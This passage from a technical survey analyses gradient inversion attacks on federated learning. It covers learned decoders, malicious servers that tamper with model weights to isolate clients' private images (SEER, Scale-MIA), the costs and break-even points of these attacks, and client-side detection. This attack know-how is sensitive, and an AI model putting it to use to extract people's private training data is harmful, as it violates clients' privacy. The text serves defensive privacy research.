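The coarse version keeps the order of the recursion but replaces the formula at each layer with a small perceptron. Each perceptron takes its layer's gradient as a unit, combines it with the estimate from the layer above, and passes on its own estimate. The perceptrons can learn to correct typical errors and fill in values the equations do not determine, because they do not have to reproduce the pseudo-inverse exactly.

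A separate perceptron for every layer becomes impractical in a deep network, so the modular version groups layers into larger blocks and inverts one block at a time. This gives up some of the known structure within each block. If a single block covered the whole network, the decoder would be much like LTI's.

Jeon and colleagues replaced R-GAP's equations at individual layers with a search through an image generator. Using the generator for one or two layers improved the results substantially, but using it for every layer made the inversion fail. This does not test GIT directly, because GIT's perceptrons learn from gradients in advance, but any layer-by-layer method has to keep early errors from spreading.

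GIT's reconstructions also lose fine detail. Chen and Liu therefore use them as starting points for gradient matching too, which then converges faster and produces better images. Unlike GIT alone, this combination needs the shared model's weights.

### A transformer for sequences of gradients

FGLA and GIT process each gradient separately, but some clients, such as robots learning to navigate from camera images, send many related gradients in a row. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a decoder called TRACE for this case in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*. The client sends one gradient per time step, and the attacker tries to recover the camera frame and the robot's action at each step. Neighbouring frames show much the same room, so earlier gradients help decode later ones.

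TRACE uses a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence by comparing its items with each other. At each time step, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the gradient, which has around a million entries, into a much shorter list.
2. The transformer combines this list with those from earlier gradients and with the frames reconstructed so far.
3. A decoder turns the result into a frame and a prediction of the action.
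4. An image encoder compresses the new frame and adds it to the sequence for the next step.

At the start of training, the transformer receives the true earlier frames. As training proceeds, TRACE replaces more of them with its own reconstructions, because a real attacker would have only reconstructions and the transformer must learn to handle their errors.

Bhujel and colleagues tested TRACE in simulated rooms it had not been trained on. The robot saw frames of 84 by 84 pixels and chose among five actions. With sequences of eight steps and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, TRACE scored 18.8 decibels and LTI 16.8. TRACE also had a better LPIPS score than LTI, 0.362 against 0.671. Its training loss included a perceptual term that tends to improve this score, but without that term it still scored 0.401.

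The gain came from the sequence and not from a better way of reading a single gradient. Bhujel and colleagues varied the number of steps, using an encoder of half the usual width:

| Gradients in the sequence | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 18.7 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 18.6 | 0.395 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 0.377 |
| 64 | 20.3 | 0.375 |

A more elaborate decoder is not necessarily better. On a single gradient, TRACE was almost four decibels worse than LTI's plain perceptron. The narrower encoder is unlikely to be the reason, since it made almost no difference with eight steps.

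In the same experiments, TRACE scored 18.7 decibels with the full gradient, 18.5 with only the gradients of the convolutional layers, and 14.1 with only those of the final layers, which choose the action and estimate future reward. This suggests that FGLA gains its speed and simplicity by discarding the part of the gradient richest in visual detail, although the final layers here are much smaller than ImageNet's 1,000-class layer. The actions remained almost perfectly recoverable in all three cases.

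Gradient matching did much worse in this test, with 8.7 decibels for Inverting Gradients and 5.5 for DLG, partly because the robot's loss depends on rewards the attacker never sees. Bhujel and colleagues gave the matching attacks a simplified loss with fixed coefficients, so even the true frame would not have reproduced the received gradient. Decoders avoid this problem because they train on gradients computed with many different rewards. TRACE, however, requires auxiliary recordings from similar tasks and a server that receives each step's gradient separately and in order. Secure aggregation would remove that access, and updates that combine several training steps may weaken the link between neighbouring gradients.

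### Diffusion models that take gradients as input

Most diffusion-based attacks, including that of Meng and colleagues, rely on what the diffusion model has learned about images. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes another such attack, Deep Generative Gradient Inversion, which uses a diffusion model in this way to recover high-resolution images and larger batches.

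*Mjolnir* (2024) instead describes a diffusion model that generates gradients. The attacker adds noise to clean gradients in many small steps and trains the model to predict that noise, with a gradient altered by the client's defence as an additional input. Given a client's noisy gradient, the model estimates the original, which the attacker can pass to an inversion method. If the attacker knows the strength of the client's noise, it can treat the received gradient as one partway through the noising process and run only the remaining denoising steps. A separate procedure is used when the strength is unknown.

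LTI trains one network to handle the noise and invert the gradient, while this approach separates the two tasks. The separation cannot extract more information about the input, since an ideal decoder trained directly on noisy gradients could carry out both steps itself, with a squared error at least as low. Separating the tasks is still useful in practice because a gradient-matching attack can use the cleaned gradient without a new objective for the defence.

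## Decoders trained together with a tampered model

The decoders described so far take the shared model's gradients as given, so they cannot tell apart batches that produce the same gradient. A malicious server chooses the weights that clients use to compute their gradients, so it can train the shared model together with the decoder to make the gradients easy to decode.

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, compare this arrangement to an encoder and a decoder, the two halves of a system that compresses data and then restores it. The client's gradient computation is the encoder. An honest-but-curious server can train only the decoder, while a malicious one can train both. Garov and colleagues take the failures of honest-server attacks as a sign that ordinary gradients often lack the information needed to recover the data. But an attack can fail even when the gradient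 contains enough information, since R-GAP recovered images almost exactly from gradients on which DLG failed. If the gradient does lack information, only a change to the shared model can help, so tests on unaltered models may understate what decoders can do.

*ARES* (2026), a malicious-server attack, assumes a server that can change the model's weights but not its architecture, which participants usually agree on in advance. The paper calls this assumption realistic because clients depend on the server for the model and cannot see how the server operates. It adds that anyone who obtains the server's state, for example in a temporary breach, could run the same attack.

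### How a linear projection isolates one image

Garov and colleagues built an attack called SEER (Secret Embedding and Reconstruction), which tries to recover one image from each batch. The server chooses a measurable property in advance. If that property is brightness, for example, the server trains the decoder to return the brightest image and ignore the others.

The decoder starts with a linear projection P, which maps the gradient to fewer dimensions. As with LTI's feature hashing, the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections:

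P(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) = P(g₁) + P(g₂) + … + P(g_B)

The server cannot project each image's gradient separately because it receives only the combined gradient. By this identity, however, if P maps every gradient except that of image k close to zero, the projected batch gradient is approximately P(g_k).

Suppose each gradient has only two entries and P adds them together. A batch contains four images, and the server wants the brightest.

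| | Gradient | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First dim image | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Second dim image | (−1, 1.1) | 0.1 |
| Third dim image | (3, −3) | 0 |
| Brightest image | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Sum, as the server receives it | (5, −1.9) | 3.1 |

The sum is very different from the brightest image's gradient, but its projection is 3.1, close to that image's 3. If the client sends the average instead, every number in the last row is divided by four, which the decoder can correct for.

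This works only because the gradients of the dim images lie almost on one line. If one of them were (1, 1) instead, any linear projection that removed both it and (2, −2) would turn every gradient into zero, including the brightest image's. There is no reason to expect the unwanted gradients to line up this way in an ordinary model. SEER therefore trains the shared model, the projection and the rest of the decoder together on auxiliary images. The training aims to shrink what remains of the unwanted images after projection and to reconstruct the chosen image accurately. The second aim is necessary because a projection that erased everything would achieve the first perfectly.

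SEER's projection learns what to discard, whereas LTI's random hashing keeps traces of every image in the batch. For small photographs, SEER's entire decoder is a single linear layer that turns gradient entries into pixel values. It uses 1.6 percent of the gradient, or roughly 180,000 entries for an 18-layer ResNet. Garov and colleagues think so few are enough because the entries are largely redundant.

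### Why a fixed threshold works in about 37 percent of batches

The projection can isolate an image only if exactly one image in the batch has the chosen property. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as "brighter than 0.65". Suppose each image passes with probability p, independently of the others. There are B ways to choose the image that passes, and the other B − 1 images must all fail, so

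P(exactly one passes) = B · p · (1 − p)^(B−1)

A strict threshold often lets no image through, and a lenient one often lets through several. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best compromise, p = 1/B, at which one image passes on average. The probability then becomes

(1 − 1/B)^(B−1)

With the best threshold, the probability that exactly one image in a batch passes is 0.5 for two images, 0.42 for four and 0.371 for 64. It falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as the batch size B grows. With 64 images, none passes in 36 percent of batches, which leaves the decoder nothing to recover. Two or more pass in another 26 percent, and their projections remain mixed.

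Batch normalisation lets the server do much better. Because it rescales features over the client's whole batch, the model's response to one image depends on the others. The effect is easiest to see if the feature is brightness itself:

| Brightness of the three images | Number above 0.65 | After normalisation | Number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 1 |

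The fixed brightness threshold fails on both batches. After normalisation, the same threshold selects one image from each, because an image's brightness is now relative to its batch. The server can therefore train the model to single out the brightest image in a batch, and there is always exactly one unless images tie. Garov and colleagues isolated a single image this way in more than 90 percent of batches, even with 512 images per batch.

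*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) explains the improvement with the formula above, which assumes that the images are independent. Batch normalisation breaks that assumption, because every image affects the mean and spread used to normalise the others.

### What SEER recovered

Garov and colleagues tested the attack on an 18-layer ResNet, using images left out of the joint training. They trained separate weights for each dataset, property and batch size, which took up to a week on one graphics processor for small photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered image scored above 19 decibels, meaning a typical error below about 11 percent of the brightness range.

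CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The PSNR values in the table are averages over all attacked batches, including those where the attack failed.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10, brightest image: success | PSNR | CIFAR-100, reddest image: success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89% | 27.2 | 97% | 29.0 |
| 128 | 94% | 28.2 | 97% | 29.3 |
| 256 | 94% | 28.5 | 98% | 28.6 |
| 512 | 88% | 23.2 | 99% | 30.5 |

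SEER succeeded in 82 percent of cases on ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, with a mean of 21.9 decibels. The choice of property mattered little. At a batch size of 128 on CIFAR-10, Garov and colleagues tried nine properties, including colours, edges and the response to a random filter, and success ranged from 80 to 98 percent.

These percentages are of batches, not images. A successful attack on a batch of 512 reveals only one image. The server also can't target a particular person's image; it recovers the one that stands out most on the chosen property. Garov and colleagues point out that this puts people with unusual data at greater risk.

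Secure aggregation lowers the success rate but does not stop the attack. Each client normalises its own batch before the protocol adds up the gradients, so the sum contains one brightest image per client. The server again needs a threshold that exactly one of them passes, so the earlier formula applies with the number of clients in place of B. This limits the success rate to 42 percent for four clients and 39 percent for eight. In experiments with 64 to 512 images in total, SEER recovered the brightest image in 41 to 53 percent of attempts and the darkest in 43 to 61 percent. Garov and colleagues suspect that the rates exceeded 1/e (about 37 percent) because the model partly learned to attack each client separately.

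With one client and 128 images, the rule designed for secure aggregation succeeded in 54 percent of batches, while the rule based on the brightest image in the batch succeeded in 94 percent. Secure aggregation therefore protects clients better than a single large batch does in this case, although the two are usually considered equivalent.

A malicious server can also tamper with the model to help gradient matching. An earlier attack called Fishing alters the model so that one image dominates the batch gradient, then recovers that image by a search. On batches of 128 images from a single class, Fishing succeeded in 77 percent of cases with a mean of 21.7 decibels, and SEER in 90 percent with 23.8. SEER's advantage was modest, but the test favoured Fishing. Fishing's weights suited single-class batches, while SEER had trained on mixed classes. Much of the gain over ordinary gradient matching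 comes from tampering with the model, whichever method then recovers the image.

Gradient matching also remains useful when the server targets a particular kind of content. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Geminio, in which the server specifies its target images in ordinary language, such as "human faces". The server trains the shared model so that matching images dominate the gradient, then applies a standard reconstruction method.

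### Recovering most of a batch with Scale-MIA

In *Scale-MIA*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) also combine a tampered model with a trained decoder, but aim to recover as many images as possible. Like FGLA, their attack recovers each image's features before decoding them. The server first trains an encoder and a decoder to compress and restore auxiliary images, then uses the encoder as the feature-extracting part of the shared model. The decoder can therefore work from features that keep much of what it needs, rather than from those of an ordinary classifier.

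The server also prepares the linear layers that follow so that their gradients keep the features of different images separate. It can then recover the features with subtractions and divisions like those described earlier for linear layers. The decoder takes these separated features as input, rather than gradients as in SEER, so its task is the same for any batch size.

The separation can fail when two images fall on the same neuron, because their features are then recovered as a mixture. If each of m images falls at random on one of k neurons, the probability that a given image has a neuron to itself is (1 − 1/k)^(m−1). The table compares this prediction with results for a small convolutional network with 1,024 neurons in its first linear layer. Shi and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 image as recovered if it scored above 18 decibels.

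| Images in the combined gradient | Predicted share alone on a neuron | Share recovered | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94% | 93% | 28.6 |
| 128 | 88% | 90% | 28.4 |
| 256 | 78% | 85% | 27.3 |
| 512 | 61% | 71% | 26.7 |
| 1,024 | 37% | 48% | 25.2 |

The prediction explains most of the decline. The recovered share is higher than predicted for large batches, perhaps because some mixed images still pass the 18-decibel mark. When there are as many images as neurons, the predicted share is again close to 1/e, but this is the share of images recovered, not the probability of recovering one. Scale-MIA recovered about 365 of 512 images, whereas SEER recovers at most one.

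Scale-MIA's recovery rate also does not depend on how the images are divided among clients. With 300 images in total, it recovered 75 to 80 percent whether they came from five clients or from thirty. Secure aggregation still hides which client an image came from, but this may protect the client less if the image itself shows a face or a name.

The attack needs two consecutive linear layers, and many modern image models have only one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a server would have to add a layer to some ResNets and vision transformers, which clients could easily notice. They tested versions of both with 512 neurons in the first linear layer, so their results may not apply to standard versions. The attack was also less effective on the vision transformer. At 64 images, it recovered 77 percent at 21.3 decibels, compared with 92 percent at 27.9 decibels for the ResNet.

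### Whether clients would notice

In 2023, Garov and colleagues found that SEER evaded the client-side checks they tried. They still considered better detection by clients the most promising defence, and others have since worked on it.

Wang and Li argue that SEER is not a serious threat in practice, because many newer networks normalise each image separately, which removes the advantage SEER gains from batch normalisation. They also argue that the clients' local training steps in FedAvg overwrite the weights the server prepared. Garov and colleagues' own results partly support the second point. When they let eight clients continue ordinary training from SEER's weights without updating the decoder, success stayed near 94 percent for two rounds, then fell to 89 percent after the third, 26 percent after the fourth and 6 percent after the fifth.

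The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the formula still allows a success rate of up to about 37 percent per batch without batch normalisation. If a server could reach that rate and attack the same client in five rounds with different batches, it would have a 90 percent chance of recovering at least one image. Garov and colleagues tested only an 18-layer ResNet, so it is unknown whether SEER would come close to this limit on other networks. Repeated attacks would also give the client more chances to notice them.

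Wang and Li also propose a detector, but they report detection results for Fishing and not for SEER. Carletti and colleagues tested client-side checks on SEER, Scale-MIA and two other attacks. The client looks for improbable patterns in the weights and compares how the new model and the model from its previous round behave on its own data. If it finds an anomaly, it refuses to train and sends no gradient.

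In simulations with 10 and 100 clients, the checks caught every attack. They also raised false alarms in up to 7 percent of ordinary rounds in the SEER experiments and up to 34 percent in the Scale-MIA experiments. With more cautious settings, the worst false-alarm rate fell to about 4 percent, and the checks still caught nearly all attacks. These results contradict the earlier finding that clients could not detect SEER, at least for the published version. Carletti and colleagues used the attacks' original code, so the tests do not show how well the checks would work against an attacker who knew about them.

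## The cost of training once and of searching every time

A learned decoder does most of its computation before the attacker reads any client's gradient, while gradient matching starts a new search for each gradient. Chen and Liu timed both approaches, letting each run until it converged. They trained LTI, a learned decoder, on 10,000 pairs of images and gradients, and compared it with Inverting Gradients (IG), a gradient-matching attack. They averaged LTI's time per image over 10,000 batches, but averaged IG's over only ten because each search took so long.

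If a search takes s seconds per image, N images take N · s seconds. A decoder that takes T seconds to train and d seconds per image needs T + N · d seconds in total. The two totals are equal at the break-even number of images:

N = T / (s − d)

For LeNet on CIFAR-10, this is 8,549 / (1,899 − 0.003), or 4.5, so the decoder is faster from the fifth image onwards.

| Data and attacked model | IG, seconds per image | LTI, seconds to train | LTI, seconds per image | Break-even number of images |
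|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1,899 | 8,549 | 0.0030 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 6,875 | 5,212 | 0.0020 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 4,103 | 10,200 | 0.0007 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 3,025 | 9,738 | 0.0029 | 3.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, training the decoder took less time than searching for a single image. Chen and Liu's own decoder, GIT, broke even with searching after 0.6 to 4.3 images in the same four tests. At these speeds, attacking 10,000 images through LeNet would take 220 days by searching for one image at a time, but 2.4 hours with LTI, nearly all of it spent on training.

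### How far the break-even point can move

The break-even numbers are this small because the searches were very slow. On the ResNets, a CIFAR-10 image took longer than an ImageNet image, although ImageNet photographs are normally much larger. Search time may therefore depend as much on when the attacker stops as on the size of the image.

IG can be slower still. *AFGI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it needs 8.5 hours to recover one ImageNet photograph on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That run used eight restarts and 192,000 iterations in total, or about six iterations per second. Even LTI's training for ImageNet, which took 10,200 seconds (about 2.8 hours), would be shorter than a single IG recovery at this speed.

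Liu and colleagues then cut the time by more than 85 percent with their own search, a single run of 10,000 iterations. It starts from a grey image and adds penalties that correct the average colours and the position of the main object. At about 1.3 hours per search, the break-even number rises to 2.2. Part of the saving may come from their processor, an A100, which is newer than the V100.

Recovering many images in one search changes the result far more. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient-matching attack on clients that train for several steps before sending an update. In its standard test, the attack recovered 50 small photographs from one client's update in 25.4 seconds, or about half a second per image, on an RTX 5070 Ti, a recent consumer graphics card. IG took even less time in the same test, but it took 1,899 seconds for one image in Chen and Liu's. Much of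 the difference must therefore come from how the researchers ran the search rather than from the method.

If gradient matching takes half a second per image, a decoder that takes 8,549 seconds to train saves time only after about 17,000 images, or 337 updates of 50 images each. This figure is rough because the two tests used different networks and possibly different hardware. A faster graphics card would not change it if both methods sped up equally. However, a decoder for 50 images at once would be larger and harder to train than one for a single image.

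Xia and colleagues doubled the number of iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 in a simplified version of their attack. The time rose from 19.9 to 38.6 seconds, but the quality stayed at 25.0 decibels. The full attack reached 26.0 decibels after about 400 iterations and gained only 0.1 more by the end. Stopping at about 400 iterations would have saved more than half the time and raised the break-even number to about 42,000 images.

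An attacker can also combine the methods by starting a search from a decoder's output. In Chen and Liu's tests, this cut IG's time from 1,899 to 158 seconds on LeNet, but only from 3,025 to 2,950 seconds on the vision transformer.

### Decoding after the weights have changed

The calculation so far assumes that one decoder works for every image. But a decoder learns from gradients computed with one set of weights, and the server changes the weights after every round. A search doesn't have this problem, because the server can run it with the weights it sent.

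In the one-weight model with a bias, a decoder trained at one value of w can fail when w changes. When w = 1, a client whose input is x sends a weight gradient of x² and a bias gradient of x. A decoder could learn to return the bias gradient, or to divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient. All the training data comes from w = 1, where both rules recover x exactly, so the data does not favour either rule. If w then rises to 1.2, a client with the input 2 sends 4.8 and 2.4. Division still gives 2, but returning the bias gradient gives 2.4.

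Chen and Liu measured the effect on real decoders. They let clients train separately on their own data, so that the clients' weights drifted apart. They then trained a decoder on one client's gradients and used it on another's. The table gives the mean squared error for LeNet on CIFAR-10, where an epoch is one pass over the client's data.

| Local training | LTI | GIT | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
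| 500 images, 20 epochs | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 images, 20 epochs | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 images, 20 epochs | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.107 |

LTI's error rose by half with the least data and more than doubled with the most. Most of the increase came early. With 10,000 images, the error had already reached 0.032 after ten epochs. Chen and Liu describe GIT as robust to such changes, and it had the lowest error in every row. But its error more than tripled in the last row, where it was only slightly lower than LTI's. GIT is designed to learn the shared model's weights implicitly, so changes to those weights may affect it more.

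Both decoders still had much lower errors than IG, but IG is a weak baseline. Its error was 0.082 before any drift, about what a plain grey image would give if pixel values were spread evenly.

On ImageNet with a ResNet, LTI's error rose only from 0.043 to 0.051–0.053, and the amount of local data made little difference. This may be because the decoder recovered little detail to begin with. Chen and Liu found that GIT did best on ImageNet photographs with large areas of uniform colour, and a decoder may need less exact knowledge of the weights to recover such images.

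The test compares clients that trained separately, not successive rounds of one federation, but it gives a rough idea of how long a decoder might last. Training for 20 epochs on 500 images in minibatches of 50 takes 200 steps. In FedSGD, the shared model takes one step per round, so a decoder might remain useful for many rounds. In FedAvg, a client can take that many steps in a single round, and the client in McMahan and colleagues' experiment took 240. Averaging many clients' results may move the shared model less than one client's training would, and the learning rate also matters.

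### Retraining every round

An attacker can restore the decoder's accuracy by retraining it on gradients computed with the new weights. If it does this every round, it pays the training time every round too. Over R rounds with n images each, the decoder takes R · (T + n · d) seconds and the search takes R · n · s. The number of rounds cancels out, so the decoder is faster only if

n > T / (s − d)

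This is the same break-even number as before, but now applied to each round separately. If a decoder stays accurate enough for k rounds, the attacker needs only 1/k of that number per round. The following totals cover ten rounds and use Chen and Liu's times for LeNet.

| Images attacked per round | Searching | Decoder trained once | Decoder retrained every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 23.7 hours |
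| 5 | 26.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 23.7 hours |
| 100 | 22 days | 2.4 hours | 23.7 hours |

Retraining therefore removes the decoder's advantage for an attacker who follows one client and receives one image's gradient per round. A server that attacks a hundred clients at once keeps the advantage as long as each search takes half an hour. With searches as fast as those of Xia and colleagues, the server would need about 17,000 images in every round, so retraining would rarely save time. Continuing to train the previous round's decoder should take less time than starting from random weights, though it is unclear how much less.

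A freshly trained decoder should also work about as well late in the shared model's training as at the start. Guo and colleagues list the model's stage of training as a factor that affects gradient matching but not trained decoders.

The server can store the weights and gradients of one round, train a decoder for exactly those weights later, and decode every gradient from that round without drift. Chen and Liu recommend decoders for real-time reconstruction, but this approach weakens that argument because the server can't start training the decoder until it knows the round's weights. Training took between 1.1 and 3.6 hours in their tests, so the first results would arrive well after the gradients.

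Retraining is harder for an attacker who gets training pairs through a compromised client, because the client would have to return gradients for thousands of examples before its weights changed.

A malicious server can avoid the problem by sending clients the weights for which it trained the decoder. With SEER, the server can use the same weights and decoder on many clients, although resending the weights would undo any progress in training the shared model.

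Gradient matching with an image generator also requires training, unless the attacker can download a suitable generator. When Chen and Liu trained the generator for GIAS from scratch, it took between 10,025 and 36,950 seconds, longer than LTI took in all four tests. The search that followed took another 187 to 3,997 seconds per image. But the attacker can reuse the generator in every round.

### Training time and memory

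Training a decoder like LTI takes little time for an attacker with one target. Wu and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per image decoder on an RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card from 2018, and about three hours per text decoder on the newer RTX 3090. Training takes longer when conditions vary, because each combination of attacked model, batch size and defence needs its own decoder. Their main image experiment covered two models, two batch sizes and four treatments of the gradient, which makes 16 decoders, or about 24 hours of training.

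Training the shared model as well takes far longer. Garov and colleagues spent up to seven days on one A100 for each version of SEER on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 14 days on the ImageNet version. A week is 112 times as long as one of Wu and colleagues' image runs. An attacker may not need a new version for every kind of data, because one trained on CIFAR-10 also recovered images from other collections. Once trained, SEER attacked 1,000 batches of small photographs in less than an hour and 100 batches of ImageNet photographs in half an hour, or 18 seconds per batch. With this longer training, SEER can recover an image from a batch of up to 512, which LTI has not done.

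Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Training the decoder with the Adam optimiser requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per weight at four bytes per number. LTI's decoder for ResNet20 has 405 million weights in its first layer, even after feature hashing has halved the length of the gradient. That layer alone takes up about 6.5 gigabytes during training, and an RTX 2080 has 8 gigabytes of memory. With 10,000 hidden units instead of 3,000, the layer would take up 21.6 gigabytes.

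The memory needed grows in proportion to the size of the attacked model. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million gradient entries, so without hashing, a first layer with 3,000 hidden units would need around 530 gigabytes during training. To keep the layer at 6.5 gigabytes, the attacker would have to hash the gradient down to 1.2 percent of its length. For BERT, hashing to 1 percent reduces the first layer's memory from about 830 gigabytes to 8.3.

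Hashing shrinks only the decoder's input. For text, LTI must also output a probability for each of about 50,000 possible words or word pieces at each of 16 positions, or 800,000 numbers in total. If the last layer connects all of these to the 1,000 hidden units before it, it has 800 million weights, more than the hashed first layer for BERT.

Gradient matching needs no such second network. The attacker stores the shared model, the trial images and the intermediate results used to compute second derivatives. The memory required also grows with the model and the batch, but starts much lower. The attack by Xia and colleagues used at most 339 megabytes to recover 50 small photographs from a small convolutional network.

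## Reconstruction quality on exact, noisy and compressed gradients

Wu and colleagues compared LTI's reconstructions of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with those of Inverting Gradients (IG) and GIAS, the gradient-matching attack that searches with an image generator. The clients sent either the exact gradient or one of three altered versions: only the signs, only the largest 1 percent of the entries, or all entries with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table gives the mean squared error when each gradient was computed from one image.

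| Attacked network | Attack | Exact | Signs only | 99% pruned | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | IG | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| LeNet | GIAS | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| LeNet | LTI | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| ResNet20 | IG | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| ResNet20 | GIAS | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| ResNet20 | LTI | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a method that ignored the gradient and always returned the average colour would have an error of about 0.06. IG beat this only on LeNet's exact gradients, and GIAS only on LeNet's exact and pruned ones. LTI's error was well below 0.06 in all eight cases.

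With four images per gradient, LTI's errors ranged from 0.015 to 0.031 on LeNet and from 0.035 to 0.039 on ResNet20. GIAS had a lower error than LTI only on LeNet's exact gradients, at 0.009. An error of 0.038 is only about 40 percent lower than the error from guessing the average colour, so LTI recovered little detail from ResNet20's batches.

### Better pictures from less information

On ResNet20, LTI did better when clients sent only the signs of their gradients. Its error fell from 0.018 to 0.013. In the supplementary results of Wu and colleagues, PSNR rose from 18.0 to 19.4 decibels and SSIM from 0.42 to 0.56, while LPIPS fell from 0.52 to 0.43. With four images per gradient, the error also fell slightly, from 0.038 to 0.035.

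The signs cannot contain more information than the exact gradient, because anyone who has the gradient can compute them. An attacker with exact gradients could keep only the signs, use the decoder trained on signs and get an error of 0.013. The higher error of 0.018 on exact gradients therefore reflects a weakness of the decoder trained on them.

The likely cause is that gradient entries can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a perceptron that receives them unscaled responds mostly to the largest. Taking signs gives all entries the same size. Feature hashing may add to the problem on ResNet20, because a small entry that shares a bin with a large one almost disappears in the sum. On LeNet, where Wu and colleagues did not use hashing, exact gradients gave much better results than signs. Training a decoder on rescaled exact gradients would test whether scale is the cause.

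An attacker can thus achieve an error at least as low as LTI's, and a better decoder could lower it further. LTI's error doesn't measure how much information a defence has removed. For the same reason, the ResNet20 results don't mean that sending gradient signs puts clients at greater risk.

### How strong the baselines were

Chen and Liu also tested IG on LeNet and CIFAR-10 but got an error of 0.082, almost four times that of Wu and colleagues and worse than returning the average colour. Their error for LTI, 0.015, was also about four times as high. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, since Chen and Liu used a different version of LeNet and trained the decoder on 10,000 pairs instead of 50,000. In both studies, IG's error was about 5.5 times LTI's.

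This agreement does not show that IG is a strong baseline in either study. In Wu and colleagues' test on exact ResNet20 gradients, IG scored 9.3 decibels and LTI scored 18.0. In Geiping and colleagues' own tests on ResNets, IG scored 14.0 to 19.8 decibels. The networks and photographs differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of LTI's lead on exact ResNet gradients comes from IG's searches going unusually badly.

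The results for GIAS disagree even more. In Wu and colleagues' test on LeNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised GIAS's error from 0.001 to 0.124. In Chen and Liu's test, noise of the same strength raised it only from 0.012 to 0.013, which was lower than LTI's 0.015. It is therefore unclear whether noise defeats searches with an image generator in general or only some implementations. Chen and Liu also report two different errors for GIAS on unaltered gradients with the same dataset and network, 0.012 in the noise test and 0.027 in the pruning test.

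IG's reconstructions got worse with noise in Chen and Liu's experiments, from 0.082 without noise to 0.105 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and 0.162 at 0.1. The reconstructions they show as evidence that IG fails come from between the 200th and 300th iterations, whereas Li and colleagues ran the same attack for 8,000 iterations on images of the same size.

The decoders' own robustness is better established. In Chen and Liu's test, noise left LTI's error at 0.015 and that of their own decoder, GIT, at 0.010. With 99 percent of the gradient entries pruned, LTI's error was 0.021 and GIT's was 0.016, compared with 0.049 for GIAS and 0.116 for DLG. At 99.9 percent, GIT's error rose to 0.040 and LTI's to 0.049, not far below the error from simply guessing the average colour.

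### How much depends on squared error

A decoder tends to average the images that fit the gradient, which lowers its squared error by at most a factor of two compared with an attack that returns one of those images at random. On LeNet, GIAS's error was 1.5 times LTI's after pruning, 6.5 times with signs and 10 times with noise. Averaging alone could explain the gap after pruning. The LPIPS scores after pruning support this, because they were nearly equal, at 0.474 for GIAS and 0.472 for LTI. With signs and noise, LTI also had the better LPIPS (0.396 against 0.471, and 0.370 against 0.568), so it recovered more of the image than this GIAS baseline.

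In Chen and Liu's tests on exact gradients, the ranking depends more on the measure:

| Data and attacked network | MSE: IG | MSE: LTI | MSE: GIT | LPIPS: IG | LPIPS: LTI | LPIPS: GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.082 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.392 | 0.220 | 0.266 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.440 | 0.396 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.161 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.851 |
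| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.175 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.837 |

GIT had the lowest squared error in all four cases. Its lead over LTI was small on the ResNets and largest on the vision transformer, which suggests that building the decoder around the attacked network helps most there. On LPIPS, however, LTI beat GIT on LeNet, and IG beat both decoders on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

LPIPS is also an unreliable measure of these reconstructions. On LeNet, DLG had a better LPIPS than GIT (0.238 against 0.266), but its squared error was seven times as high and its SSIM was much worse (0.085 against 0.553). All the ImageNet LPIPS scores are above 0.8, so neither kind of attack alone reconstructed these photographs well.

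### Adapting the search to a defence

Wu and colleagues' baselines performed worse than LTI even when their objectives were adapted to signs and pruning, but other adapted objectives might work better.

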